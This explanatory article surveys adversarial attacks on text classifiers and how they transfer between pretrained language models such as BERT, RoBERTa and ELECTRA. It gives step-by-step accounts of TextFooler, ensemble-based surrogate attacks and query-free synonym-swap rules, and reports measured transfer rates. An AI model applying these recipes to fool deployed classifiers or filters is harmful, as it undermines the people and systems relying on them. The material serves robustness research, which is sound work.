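# Transfer of adversarial text between pretrained language models, and the fall from GLUE to AdvGLUE scores

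## What is an adversarial text example, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, while people would still give it the original label. In text, the alteration may be a misspelt word, a synonym or an added web address. Text altered to make one language model err often makes other models err too, and researchers call this transfer.

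The effect can look large. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports results for ELECTRA-Large, a language model that researchers at Stanford and Google released in 2020. The model averages 93.16 out of 100 on ordinary test data from GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, but 41.69 on AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of five of those tasks. The automatic attacks used to build AdvGLUE targeted BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, not ELECTRA. AdvGLUE also includes some human-written items.

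### How these models learn

These models are first pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text, which teaches them general-purpose numerical representations of words in context. They are then fine-tuned separately for each task, with a small classifier on top, using between about 2,500 and nearly 400,000 labelled examples. A "GLUE score for ELECTRA" is therefore an average over several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network.

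The models differ mainly in their pretraining. BERT's pretraining hides about 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the network to restore them. RoBERTa's pretraining uses the same task with about 17 times as much computation.

For ELECTRA, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, changed the exercise itself. A small network, the generator, fills the hidden positions with plausible guesses. The main network, the discriminator, then has to decide for every word whether it is original or a replacement. Take the sentence "the dog chased the ball". If the generator puts "dropped" in place of "chased", the discriminator should flag that word and pass the other four. For position $t$ in a text $x$ it outputs

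$$D(x,t) = \text{sigmoid}(w^T h(x)_t),$$

where $h(x)_t$ is the network's vector for that position, $w$ is a set of learned weights, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability that the word is genuine. If the generator happens to guess the original word, that word counts as genuine. After pretraining, the researchers throw the generator away and fine-tune the discriminator. The gain is efficiency: the network learns from every position instead of from the hidden 15%, and it roughly matched RoBERTa on GLUE with less than a quarter of the computation.

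ELECTRA's pretraining in spotting swapped words is weaker evidence than it seems that the model is prepared for word-swap attacks. Clark and colleagues trained the generator to imitate real text, not to fool the discriminator, so the pretraining included no replacements chosen to cause errors. Noticing that a word is out of place is also a different skill from classifying the sentence correctly despite it.

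### The five tasks

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English datasets, and AdvGLUE uses five of them. The inputs below come from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), shortened in places. The last column gives the accuracy of always answering with the most common label in AdvGLUE's test set.

| Task | What the model decides | Example and its label | Labels | Random guessing | Commonest label |
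|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a line from a film review positive or negative? | Praise for a director "who artfully bends technical know-how to the service of psychological insight": positive | 2 | 50% | 58% |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | "What attributes would have made you highly desirable in ancient Rome?", paired with a question about getting a first job in IT: not duplicates | 2 | 50% | 70% |
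| MNLI | Does a premise entail a hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | Premise: a speaker from Saint Louis remembers the Cardinals as mostly losing. Hypothesis: "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won." Contradiction | 3 | 33% | 38% |
| QNLI | Does a sentence from Wikipedia contain the answer to a question? | "Where did Jebe die?", with a sentence that places the death on the way back to Samarkand: yes | 2 | 50% | 59% |
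| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | First text: about 3,000 people in Slovenia told the 1991 census that they were ethnic Italians. Second text: "Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants." Does not follow | 2 | 50% | 60% |

Accuracy is the measure throughout, but the benchmark also reports F1 for QQP. In GLUE's version of QQP, 63% of the pairs are not duplicates, so a program that never answered "duplicate" would reach 63% accuracy without any understanding. Its F1 would be zero, because F1 combines the share of claimed duplicates that are real with the share of real duplicates that the model finds.

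The AdvGLUE average weights every task equally. Random guessing would score about 45 (a little under 47, the plain average of the guessing column, because F1 lowers the QQP score). ELECTRA-Large scores 41.69, which is below chance. A model that simply could no longer understand the text would score near chance. Scoring below it requires inputs that push the model towards the wrong label, as adversarial examples are designed to do.

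### How a word-substitution attack works

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example for images as a natural-looking input $\tilde{x}$, made by a small, deliberate change to a real input $x$, that causes the network to give a wrong output. The size of the change is the distance $\|x-\tilde{x}\|$, which can be so small that people can't tell the two images apart.

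Words do not allow this. A pixel can change by a hair, but the smallest possible edit to a sentence is a different character, and anyone can see it. Attacks on text therefore put a floor under similarity of meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require of an altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$ that

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

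where $F$ is the model, $\text{Sim}$ is a measure of similarity and $\epsilon$ is the least similarity the attacker will accept. Their attack, TextFooler, is one of the 14 methods behind AdvGLUE. It runs as follows.

1. Rank the words. The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops. For word $w_i$ and label $Y$ the score is $F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \text{ without } w_i)$. If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, the rise in confidence in the new label goes on top. Function words such as "the" and "when" drop out of the ranking.
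2. List substitutes. For the highest-ranked word, the attack looks up the 50 nearest words in a collection of word vectors designed for finding synonyms. It keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and the same part of speech.
3. Check similarity. Each candidate goes into the sentence, and a separate sentence-encoding network compares the new version with the old. Versions below the threshold go out.
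4. Replace. The attack runs the model on the surviving versions. If any of them changes the prediction, it takes the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the substitution that lowers the model's confidence most and returns to step 2 with the next word.

This procedure replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" in a scathing line about a film's characters, which changed how a recurrent network trained on film reviews classified it. The procedure also reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on reviews averaging 20 words. It changed about one word in six and queried the model 166 times per review.

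Most of the drop in accuracy depends on step 1. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still got 68.3% right.

The steps don't directly test the other half of the definition, that people would still give the original label, and use a similarity score as a proxy. Human judges gave the original and altered text the same label for 92% of a sample of film reviews, and for 85% of a sample of sentence pairs from SNLI, an inference dataset similar to MNLI. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the correct label changes. "A kid is running" follows from a premise about a kid in a red hat, but "A girl is running" does not, so a model that changes its answer is right to do so. This counts as a successful attack, but the altered text is not an adversarial example. AdvGLUE's builders used human annotators to filter out such cases.

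One item that survived praises a film, saying its "primitive force" seems to "bubble up from the vast collective memory of the combatants". The attack changed only "bubble" to "bybble", replacing the first u with y, which is next to u on an English keyboard. A person would still read the review as positive, but BERT, RoBERTa and the RoBERTa ensemble all classified it as negative.

These models can cope with ordinary typos. GLUE data contain many of them, such as "OPPERTINUTY" for "opportunity" in the table's question about IT jobs, and models score above 90 on such material. "Bybble" is different because an algorithm chose it by searching for a harmful misspelling.

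That algorithm was not TextFooler. AdvGLUE credits the example to CompAttack, which does not delete words one by one to see what happens. It works on the numerical vectors that represent the words inside the model and minimises

$$\|e^*\|_p + c \cdot g(x').$$

The first term measures the size of the change, the second measures how far the altered text $x'$ is from producing the wrong answer, and $c$ sets the balance between them. The search stays close to a permitted set of typos, synonyms and words that fit the context.

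### Surrogates, targets and two rates

CompAttack needs white-box access, which means the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and calculate how each part of the input affects the output. TextFooler works with black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, along with the confidence scores in TextFooler's case.

A transfer attack doesn't need to query the target model to find adversarial text. The attacker runs the whole search on a surrogate model, which may be a copy on their own machine, and then gives the finished text to the target. In AdvGLUE, BERT and the RoBERTa models are the surrogates, and ELECTRA is one of the targets.

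Two rates describe what happens. Let $f$ be the surrogate, $g$ the target, $y$ the correct label of an input $x$, and $A(x)$ the altered version. The attack success rate is the share of inputs the surrogate first got right that it gets wrong after the attack:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{x : f(x) = y \text{ and } f(A(x)) \neq y\}}{\#\{x : f(x) = y\}}.$$

Call the inputs counted in the numerator $S$. The transfer rate is the share of $S$ whose altered versions also fool the target:

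$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\#\{x \in S : g(A(x)) \neq y\}}{\#S}.$$

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measure transfer by attacking a source model, drawing 500 of the examples that fooled it, and recording what percentage another model also misclassifies.

Suppose an attacker starts with 1,000 film reviews, and the surrogate classifies 900 of them correctly. The attacker leaves out the other 100 because the surrogate already gets them wrong. The attack makes the surrogate misclassify 600 of the 900, so its success rate is 600/900, or 67%. The attacker then passes those 600 altered reviews to the target, which gets 240 wrong, so the transfer rate is 240/600, or 40%. Those 240 errors are only 24% of the original 1,000 reviews, so it is hard to judge the overall damage from a transfer rate without also knowing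 the success rate.

The 240 may also include errors that the alteration did not cause, because the formula does not account for whether the target classified the original reviews correctly. If the target would have got 60 of the 600 originals wrong anyway, as many as 60 of the "transferred" errors may be unrelated to the alteration. The correction is small for accurate models but can be most of the figure for weak ones.

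Published tables often report accuracies instead, so the reader has to convert them. BERT's drop in accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% is an attack success rate of 74.5/86.0, or about 87%. In the same study, an older inference network called InferSent correctly classified 49.4% of the SNLI examples made against another, ESIM, so 50.6% of them transferred. Of the examples made against InferSent, 37.3% transferred to ESIM. A transfer rate is specific to the source model, the target model, the attack and the dataset.

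ELECTRA's score of 41.69 is an accuracy of this kind, but subtracting it from 100 does not give a transfer rate. AdvGLUE mixes human-written items with machine-altered ones, and most of the machine-altered ones had to fool all three surrogates to be included.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers first found and named adversarial examples in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ output a chosen wrong label $l$, so that $f(x+r) = l$. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

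To test whether each of these changes exploited an accident of one network's training, the researchers gave the altered images to other networks, some with different architectures or settings and some trained on a separate half of the data. Many of the images fooled those networks too.

The share of adversarial examples that transferred depended heavily on the pair of models. On handwritten digits, the rates between different networks ranged from 2% to 87%. The highest rate was between two simple linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting. Between two networks with hidden layers of different widths, the rate was 20.3% in one direction and 6.6% in the other. Even the lower rate is meaningful, because Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise stronger than the adversarial change caused no errors in either of those networks.

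Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), called this spread across architectures and training sets "the most intriguing fact" about adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues took the question beyond neural networks in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), they found transfer among logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and deep networks. They also attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google as black boxes. An attacker could then train a surrogate model that draws similar boundaries between the classes, use full access to it to create adversarial examples, and send those examples to a target model whose internals they cannot access.

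*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), another survey, cites early work by Liu and colleagues that found a limit on transfer between large image models. It was easy to find examples that also made a second model err, but examples built to produce a particular wrong label rarely produced that same label in the second model. With only two labels, causing any error and causing a particular error are the same thing, because there is only one wrong label. Four of AdvGLUE's five tasks have two labels, and the fifth, MNLI, has three.

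## How often does adversarial text transfer, and what decides it?

Most measured transfer rates between text classifiers lie between about 15% and 50%. The rate for a given pair of models depends a good deal on how each model splits up its input, and much less on how many layers it has. Yuan and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate these influences, in a study that first appeared in 2020 and was published in 2021.

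### Changing one thing at a time

The study covers 63 classifiers. Sixty of them combine ten networks with six kinds of input. The networks are LSTMs, which read text in order, bidirectional LSTMs, which read it both ways, and convolutional networks, which look at short stretches of text. They have between one and six layers. The input is whole words, single characters or both. Word-based models start from random word vectors or from ready-made ones (GloVe, word2vec or fastText), and models that take both words and characters start from ELMo, a pretrained network. The other three classifiers are BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and all three split text into sub-words.

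Every classifier learned to tell positive from negative film reviews and to sort AG News items into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Yuan and colleagues then ran two attacks, both of which replace words with synonyms of the same part of speech from the dictionary WordNet. PWWS is greedy, like TextFooler, and chooses replacements one at a time. GA is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most damaging ones. For each source model, the researchers attacked 1,000 test texts and tried 500 of the altered texts that fooled it on the other models.

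Some targets are fragile and fail on almost anything, which pushes up every transfer rate into them. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each model twice, with identical settings but different random starting weights, attacked one copy and tested the other. The share of examples that fools the second copy is the target's base rate. It is roughly the most that a single surrogate can achieve, since no other model should resemble the target so closely. With $b_t$ for the base rate of target $t$ and $r(s,t)$ for the transfer rate from source $s$, the quantity of interest is the shortfall

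$$b_t - r(s,t).$$

In their illustration, model C's examples fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time. A's base rate is 90% and B's is 60%, so C falls 20 points short on A and 10 on B. By that measure, C is a better surrogate for B than for A, even though its examples fool A more often.

To isolate a factor, they changed that factor and held the rest fixed. For a two-layer LSTM with random word vectors, they measured the effect of architecture by attacking a two-layer convolutional network and a two-layer bidirectional LSTM, also with random word vectors. The average shortfalls, as fractions of the examples tested, were:

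| What differs between source and target | AG News, PWWS | AG News, GA | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation (words, characters or both) | 0.286 | 0.030 | 0.285 | 0.049 |
| Architecture | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.021 |
| Word vectors | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.114 | 0.015 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

Under PWWS on AG News, transfer falls by 28.6 percentage points when the surrogate's tokenisation differs from the target's, and by 6.6 points when its number of layers differs. The tokenisation mismatch reduces transfer more in all four columns.

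The size of the shortfall depends on the attack as well as the models. Tokenisation accounts for a 29-point shortfall under PWWS, but the largest shortfall under GA is 4.9 points, so an attacker who uses GA loses little by picking an unsuitable surrogate. GA also succeeds more often when it attacks a model directly (82% against 69% for PWWS, averaged over the 63 models on AG News), so it may damage each text enough to fool models of any kind.

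The ranking compares the capacity of one-layer models with that of models with at most six layers, so it provides little evidence about models with billions of parameters. Its tokenisation comparison is also partly confounded by pretraining, because the models that take both words and characters also benefit from ELMo's pretraining.

The effect of tokenisation is easy to see with purely character-based models. On AG News, PWWS examples made against one word-based model fooled other word-based models 39% to 50% of the time, but character-based models only about 22% of the time. Examples made against character-based models fooled word-based models 23% to 26% of the time.

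### Transfer runs better in one direction

Averaged by architecture, the raw transfer rates for AG News under PWWS look like this, in per cent:

| Attacked model | Tested on LSTM | Tested on bidirectional LSTM | Tested on convolutional | Tested on BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| Convolutional | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
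| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Examples made against LSTMs fool BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT 19% of the time, while examples made against those three fool LSTMs nearly 36% of the time. Examples transfer within the BERT family about 40% of the time, and of these rates, this one is closest to ELECTRA's situation in AdvGLUE.

The asymmetry seems to come only in small part from the BERT family being harder to fool in general. The transfer rate to LSTMs drops 9 points, from 44.8% to 35.7%, when the examples come from the BERT family instead of from other LSTMs. The rate to the BERT family drops more than 20 points, from 39.6% to 19.0%, when the examples come from LSTMs instead of from within the family.

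Yuan and colleagues think the BERT family resists adversarial examples made for other models because it was pretrained on far more text and uses sub-words. They also suggest that it relies on more of the words in a sentence, so changing a few does less harm. In the headline "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings" and the sentence after it, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how much the probability of the right label fell. Most models depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while the BERT family relied on more words. The explanation is plausible, but one headline is thin evidence. The BERT models also differ from the LSTMs in architecture, size, pretraining and tokenisation, so the table doesn't show which of these matters.

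### Attacking several models at once

An attack on a single surrogate tends to find weaknesses peculiar to that model. Text altered to fool several different models relies less on such weaknesses, so it is more likely to fool other models too. Yuan and colleagues took this idea from work on images. They combined several models into an ensemble by averaging their output scores, then attacked the ensemble.

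The remaining problem was which models to put in. With 63 candidates there are too many combinations to try, so they used a second genetic algorithm, this time to search over sets of models. It scores a set $S$ by

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\ \max_{s \in S,\ s \neq t}\ \min_{a \in A}\ r(s,t,a),$$

where $T$ is the pool of models, $A$ is the set of attacks and $r(s,t,a)$ is the transfer rate from $s$ to $t$ under attack $a$. For every model in the pool, the formula finds the member of $S$ whose examples transfer to it best, judged by that member's weaker attack, and then averages over the pool. A set scores well if each model in the pool has at least one good surrogate in it. Five near-identical LSTMs would score badly. The algorithm merges two promising sets, draws a new set of the right size from the mixture, sometimes swaps one member at random, and repeats.

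One four-model set that the selection method produced for AG News contains an LSTM with ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM with GloVe vectors, a convolutional network with fastText vectors, and RoBERTa. The method's sets usually beat those picked by a senior researcher, who started from the best single surrogate and added models unlike it. Adversarial text made with either kind of ensemble transferred better than text made with single models. Its transfer rate sometimes exceeded the average base rate, meaning that the ensemble was a better surrogate than a second copy of the target would have been. The gains shrank beyond six members.

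Later work refines the recipe. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, object to treating all members equally, since some are better surrogates than others and the attacker can't know which without querying the target. Their method draws many random weightings of the ensemble, keeps a varied selection and runs several rounds of the attack under each, every round yielding one candidate text. For a text $\bar{X}$ with correct label $y$ it tries to push down

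$$\delta = \sum_{n} w_n\left(M_n(\bar{X},y) - \max_{y' \neq y} M_n(\bar{X},y')\right),$$

the weighted margin by which the members $M_n$ prefer the right label to its closest rival. Each round first replaces more words than the limit allows, then restores original words until the text is back within it.

Liu and colleagues look for the candidates whose close variants also leave the ensemble with low confidence in the correct label. If a text fools the ensemble only in one exact wording, a target with slightly different decision boundaries may well classify it correctly. They report higher success than earlier transfer attacks on four datasets and on commercial services from Google and Alibaba. However, they count an attack as a success if any one of several candidates fools the target, which is an easier test than the single-example transfer rate.

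An attacker can also search for text that does *not* transfer. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tested three models of similar size (Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They edited the questions to mislead one model, using either a word-level or a character-level attack, and then measured the accuracy of all three. Under the ordinary attacks, the targeted model and the other two lost similar amounts of accuracy, with average differences rarely above 5 points. That looks like strong transfer, though the models may have failed on different questions.

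The researchers then kept an edit only if the attacked model got the question wrong and the other two still got it right. These selective edits could lower one model's score without lowering the others', even within one model family. This is less surprising than it sounds, since the search checked edits against those other models. But it does show that a transfer rate depends partly on what the attacker was looking for.

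### Replacement rules that need no model

Yuan and colleagues also asked whether the ensemble's weaknesses could be written as a list of word swaps. For every training text, they tried every permitted synonym for every word and recorded how far the ensemble's scores moved away from the correct label and towards the others. A swap's strength, $h(y, w \rightarrow \hat{w})$, is the average of this shift over all the texts where the swap occurs. Here $y$ is the correct label, $w$ the original word and $\hat{w}$ its replacement. To attack a new text, the attacker makes the strongest available swap, then the next strongest, up to 30% of the words, without any search or queries to the target.

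One of the rules for negative film reviews replaces "routine" with "everyday". In the training data, "routine" appears mostly in negative reviews and "everyday" mostly in positive ones, which hints at a cause in the data. Replacing "cut" with "contract" in a news item about NASA (as in "contract the space agency's budget") fooled all 63 models.

On AG News, the rules succeeded against 69.0% of texts, averaged over the 63 models. PWWS succeeded against 69.1%, using about 176 queries to the target for each text. On film reviews, the rules succeeded against 87.7% and PWWS against 92.0%. BERT was again harder to fool. The rules succeeded against it on 33.0% of AG News texts and 58.3% of film reviews, while PWWS reached 78.5% on film reviews.

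Those averages slightly overstate how well the rules transfer, because the 63 models include the six in the ensemble used to find the rules. A repeat of the whole procedure on the inference dataset SNLI is more convincing, because it tested the rules on three models not used to find them. Against one of these, the pretrained model XLNet, the rules succeeded 68.4% of the time, compared with 67.7% for TextFooler, which used about 24 queries per example.

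Some rules change the meaning of the text when they should preserve it. One rule for positive reviews replaces "average" with "mediocre", which is harsher, so a model could reasonably predict a less positive sentiment after the change.

### BERT as source and target

Two attack papers from the same period contain small transfer tables for BERT. Jin and colleagues collected the TextFooler examples that had fooled one model and tested the other models on them, using SNLI and IMDB, a set of film reviews averaging 215 words. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, did much the same with IMDB and MNLI. Their attack uses an ordinary pretrained BERT to generate replacement words that fit the context. Both papers report accuracies, which the table below converts to error rates for selected pairs. The last column gives the tested model's error rate on unaltered text.

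| Study | Dataset | Attacked model | Tested model | Errors on altered text | Errors on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | IMDB | Convolutional | BERT | 9.8% | 9.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | IMDB | LSTM | Convolutional | 25.1% | 10.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | IMDB | BERT | LSTM | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| Jin and colleagues | SNLI | ESIM | BERT | 40.7% | 10.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | SNLI | BERT | ESIM | 45.4% | 13.5% |
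| Li and colleagues | IMDB | LSTM | BERT-base | 17% | 9.1% |
| Li and colleagues | IMDB | BERT-large | BERT-base | 29% | 9.1% |
| Li and colleagues | IMDB | BERT-base | BERT-large | 14% | 1.8% |
| Li and colleagues | MNLI | ESIM | BERT-base | 40% | 14.9% |
| Li and colleagues | MNLI | BERT-large | BERT-base | 55% | 14.9% |
| Li and colleagues | MNLI | BERT-base | BERT-large | 57% | 13.6% |

Transfer looks weaker for some pairs when compared with the last column, which gives error rates on ordinary reviews. BERT's error rate on examples made against the convolutional network is 9.8%, hardly above its rate on ordinary reviews, so almost nothing transferred.

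On MNLI, adversarial examples transfer more often between models pretrained in the same way. BERT-base and BERT-large differ in size but share a pretraining method, and more than half of the examples made against either one fool the other. Examples made against ESIM, an older network not pretrained this way, fool them about 40% of the time. The effect is less consistent on IMDB. Examples made against BERT-large fool BERT-base far more often than those made against an LSTM (29% against 17%), but examples made against BERT-base fool BERT-large only slightly more often than the LSTM examples do (14% against 13%).

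Both papers conclude that adversarial text transfers more in inference than in review classification, but this may not hold generally. In *BERT-ATTACK*, people were also less accurate on the altered texts than on the originals, falling from 91% to 85% on IMDB and from 90% to 70% on MNLI. An edit that changes the right answer will "fool" every competent model and so count as transfer. Such edits probably account for part of the high transfer rates in inference. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) found the opposite order, with more transfer on Yelp reviews than on MNLI, but wrongly presents this result as agreeing with Jin and colleagues.

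### Larger models

The best recent measurements come from decision models, which take an instruction and an input and return a choice or a score without writing a reply. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a decision model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. They made 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 inputs, mostly by editing characters, words or sentences, and tested five other models on the same versions without adapting them. The tasks include SST-2, the film-review task that AdvGLUE also uses.

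They also checked whether the edits preserved the original labels by having two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answer each altered item without seeing the reference answer. An edit passed only if both models gave the original label. The table shows the percentage of inputs for which at least one altered version caused an error, first for all edits and then only for those that passed. The SST-2 figures are for the format in which the model picks one of the listed options.

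| Model | SST-2, all edits | SST-2, checked | All tasks, all edits | All tasks, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (attacked) | 93.9 | 73.5 | 69.7 | 36.6 |
| KEV | 70.2 | 34.0 | 49.1 | 20.0 |
| AutoTrust | 75.5 | 24.5 | 48.8 | 12.5 |
| OpenJEV | 64.6 | 16.7 | 45.4 | 12.8 |
| Bosun | 68.1 | 31.9 | 38.9 | 22.5 |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6 | 38.8 | 51.9 | 19.5 |

These figures count only inputs that the tested model got right beforehand, which excludes its ordinary errors. They are not strict transfer rates, though, because each input had between seven and eight altered versions on average, any of which could succeed, and the pool includes versions that had failed against Jev. The SST-2 columns are based on 50 reviews, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

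Even so, the effect of the label check is too large to be noise. On SST-2, the edits appear to fool the five other models 65% to 78% of the time before the check, but only 17% to 39% after it. The check may be too strict, since it discards any edit that confuses either of the two checking models, even if a person would have read it correctly. But a transfer rate measured without checking the labels is likely too high, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

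A strong attack on the surrogate does not guarantee much transfer. Charmer, a character-level attack, used about 5,800 queries per input on four of the tasks, compared with about 330 for TextFooler, but most of what it gained from the longer search was specific to the surrogate, Jev. Among edits that passed the label check, Charmer fooled Jev on 93.1% of inputs and the other models on 13% to 28%. TextFooler fooled Jev on 17.0% and the others on 5% to 13%.

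Bosun has 1.7 billion parameters, KEV 9 billion and AutoTrust 27 billion. Across all tasks, the checked rates fall as size increases, from 22.5% to 20.0% to 12.5%, while the unchecked rates, if anything, rise. This may be because larger models follow the meaning more closely, even when an edit has changed it, and the unchecked rates include those cases as failures. But these models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size.

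Comparisons within one model family show no clear trend with size. Lan and colleagues also tested 30 models on 141 edits, chosen partly because they fooled several models. Three of the 30 were versions of one model, OneJev, none of which was used to choose the edits. The 4-billion-parameter version fell from 76.6% accuracy to 57.4%, the 9-billion version from 85.8% to 56.0%, and the 27-billion version from 87.2% to 62.4%. The smallest model lost the fewest points, but the largest still scored highest. Direct attacks also give mixed results. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger classifiers from the Pythia family took more attack steps to fool, while Qwen2.5 classifiers took about the same number regardless of size.

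Shared ancestry seems to matter more than size, although its effect depends on what the models share. AutoTrust's developers trained its fast decision component to imitate Jev, the model under attack, yet the component has the lowest checked rate of the five. A model trained to copy another's answers evidently need not inherit its weak points, but shared pretraining does seem to pass them on. Among 19 language models, *AnchorRep* (2026) found higher average transfer within families than across them, though it covers attacks on chat models' safety training, not classification. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found the same kind of dependence in image models, where a shared base network mattered more for one attack and shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another.

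Transfer is incomplete even when the model stays the same and only the form of the question changes. Lan and colleagues took edits designed to mislead Jev when it picked from a list of options, then reused them when it instead judged a statement about each option. On four tasks, the share of edits that caused an error fell from 28.7% to 20.3%. On SST-2 alone, the drop was smaller, from 27.0% to 23.5%.

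## Why do different models fail on the same altered text?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for transfer, each with its own prediction. The explanations overlap a good deal, since a word that predicts a label by accident is one kind of fragile feature, and two models that rely on it will also compute similar functions. In the table, a model's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest.

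| Explanation | What it predicts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on similar data compute similar functions | Changes to the input transfer. Changes to a model's internal numbers don't, unless the models' internals line up. | Image classifiers, language models |
| The two models' gradients point the same way | Transfer rises with the alignment of the gradients and with the size of the target's gradient. | Handwritten digits, Android malware |
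| Models rely on the same predictive but fragile features | Transfer is highest to architectures that learn the surrogate's fragile features best. | Images only |
| Datasets contain word-label shortcuts | Word swaps chosen from the training data alone, without any model, fool many models. | Text |

### Similar functions, different insides

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, start with two networks that give the same output for every input but reach it differently. The first turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, its internal representation $\phi(x)$, and combines them using weights $w$:

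$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

The second network re-expresses the representation through an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^T w.$$

The two adjustments cancel, so $\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^T w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x)$ for every input. If an attacker changes $x$ to $x+\delta_{\text{data}}$ and one network gives a wrong answer, the other gives the same wrong answer, so transfer is perfect.

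Now suppose the attacker leaves the input alone and adds $\delta$ to the internal representation. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The second network's output becomes

$$(Q^T w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)+\delta) = w\cdot\phi(x) + w\cdot(Q\delta),$$

so the harm is the same only if $w\cdot(Q\delta) = w\cdot\delta$.

For example, suppose each network's representation has two numbers. Let $w=(1,0)$ and $\phi(x)=(2,5)$, so the first network's output is 2, and let $Q$ be a quarter turn anticlockwise. The second network then has the representation $(5,-2)$ and the weights $(0,-1)$, so its output is also 2. Adding $(-3,0)$ to the first network's representation lowers its output to −1. Adding the same vector to the second network's representation leaves its output at 2, because its weight on the first number is 0.

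For a random rotation $Q$, the outcome is nearly as bad for the attacker. The most damaging change of a given size to the first network lies along $w$, and the share of its harm that carries over is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version. $R$ is negative half the time, in which case the attack helps the second network. Its expected size is approximately $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 1,024 internal numbers, the width of ELECTRA-Large's internal vectors, that is $\sqrt{2/(\pi\cdot 1024)}$, or about 2.5% of the original harm. The chance that even a tenth of the harm carries over, in either direction, is at most about 1.2%.

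The first half of this derivation must be true, because networks that compute the same function make the same mistakes. But it doesn't show how similar the functions of separately trained networks are. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy on ordinary test items must both be right on at least 90% of those items, but that overlap doesn't limit how much they can differ on altered items.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same architecture (ResNet18), trained from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single change that would make a classifier assign all of them to another chosen class. Changes to the images fooled the other classifiers about as often as the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal representations worked on the attacked classifiers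 but largely failed on the others. Some changes to the first layer's representations did transfer, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much at that layer. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once did not improve transfer, although attacking an ensemble helps considerably with text. Copies of one architecture may be too similar for an ensemble to help.

Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. Attacks on internal representations rarely transferred between models unless their representations were already closely aligned.

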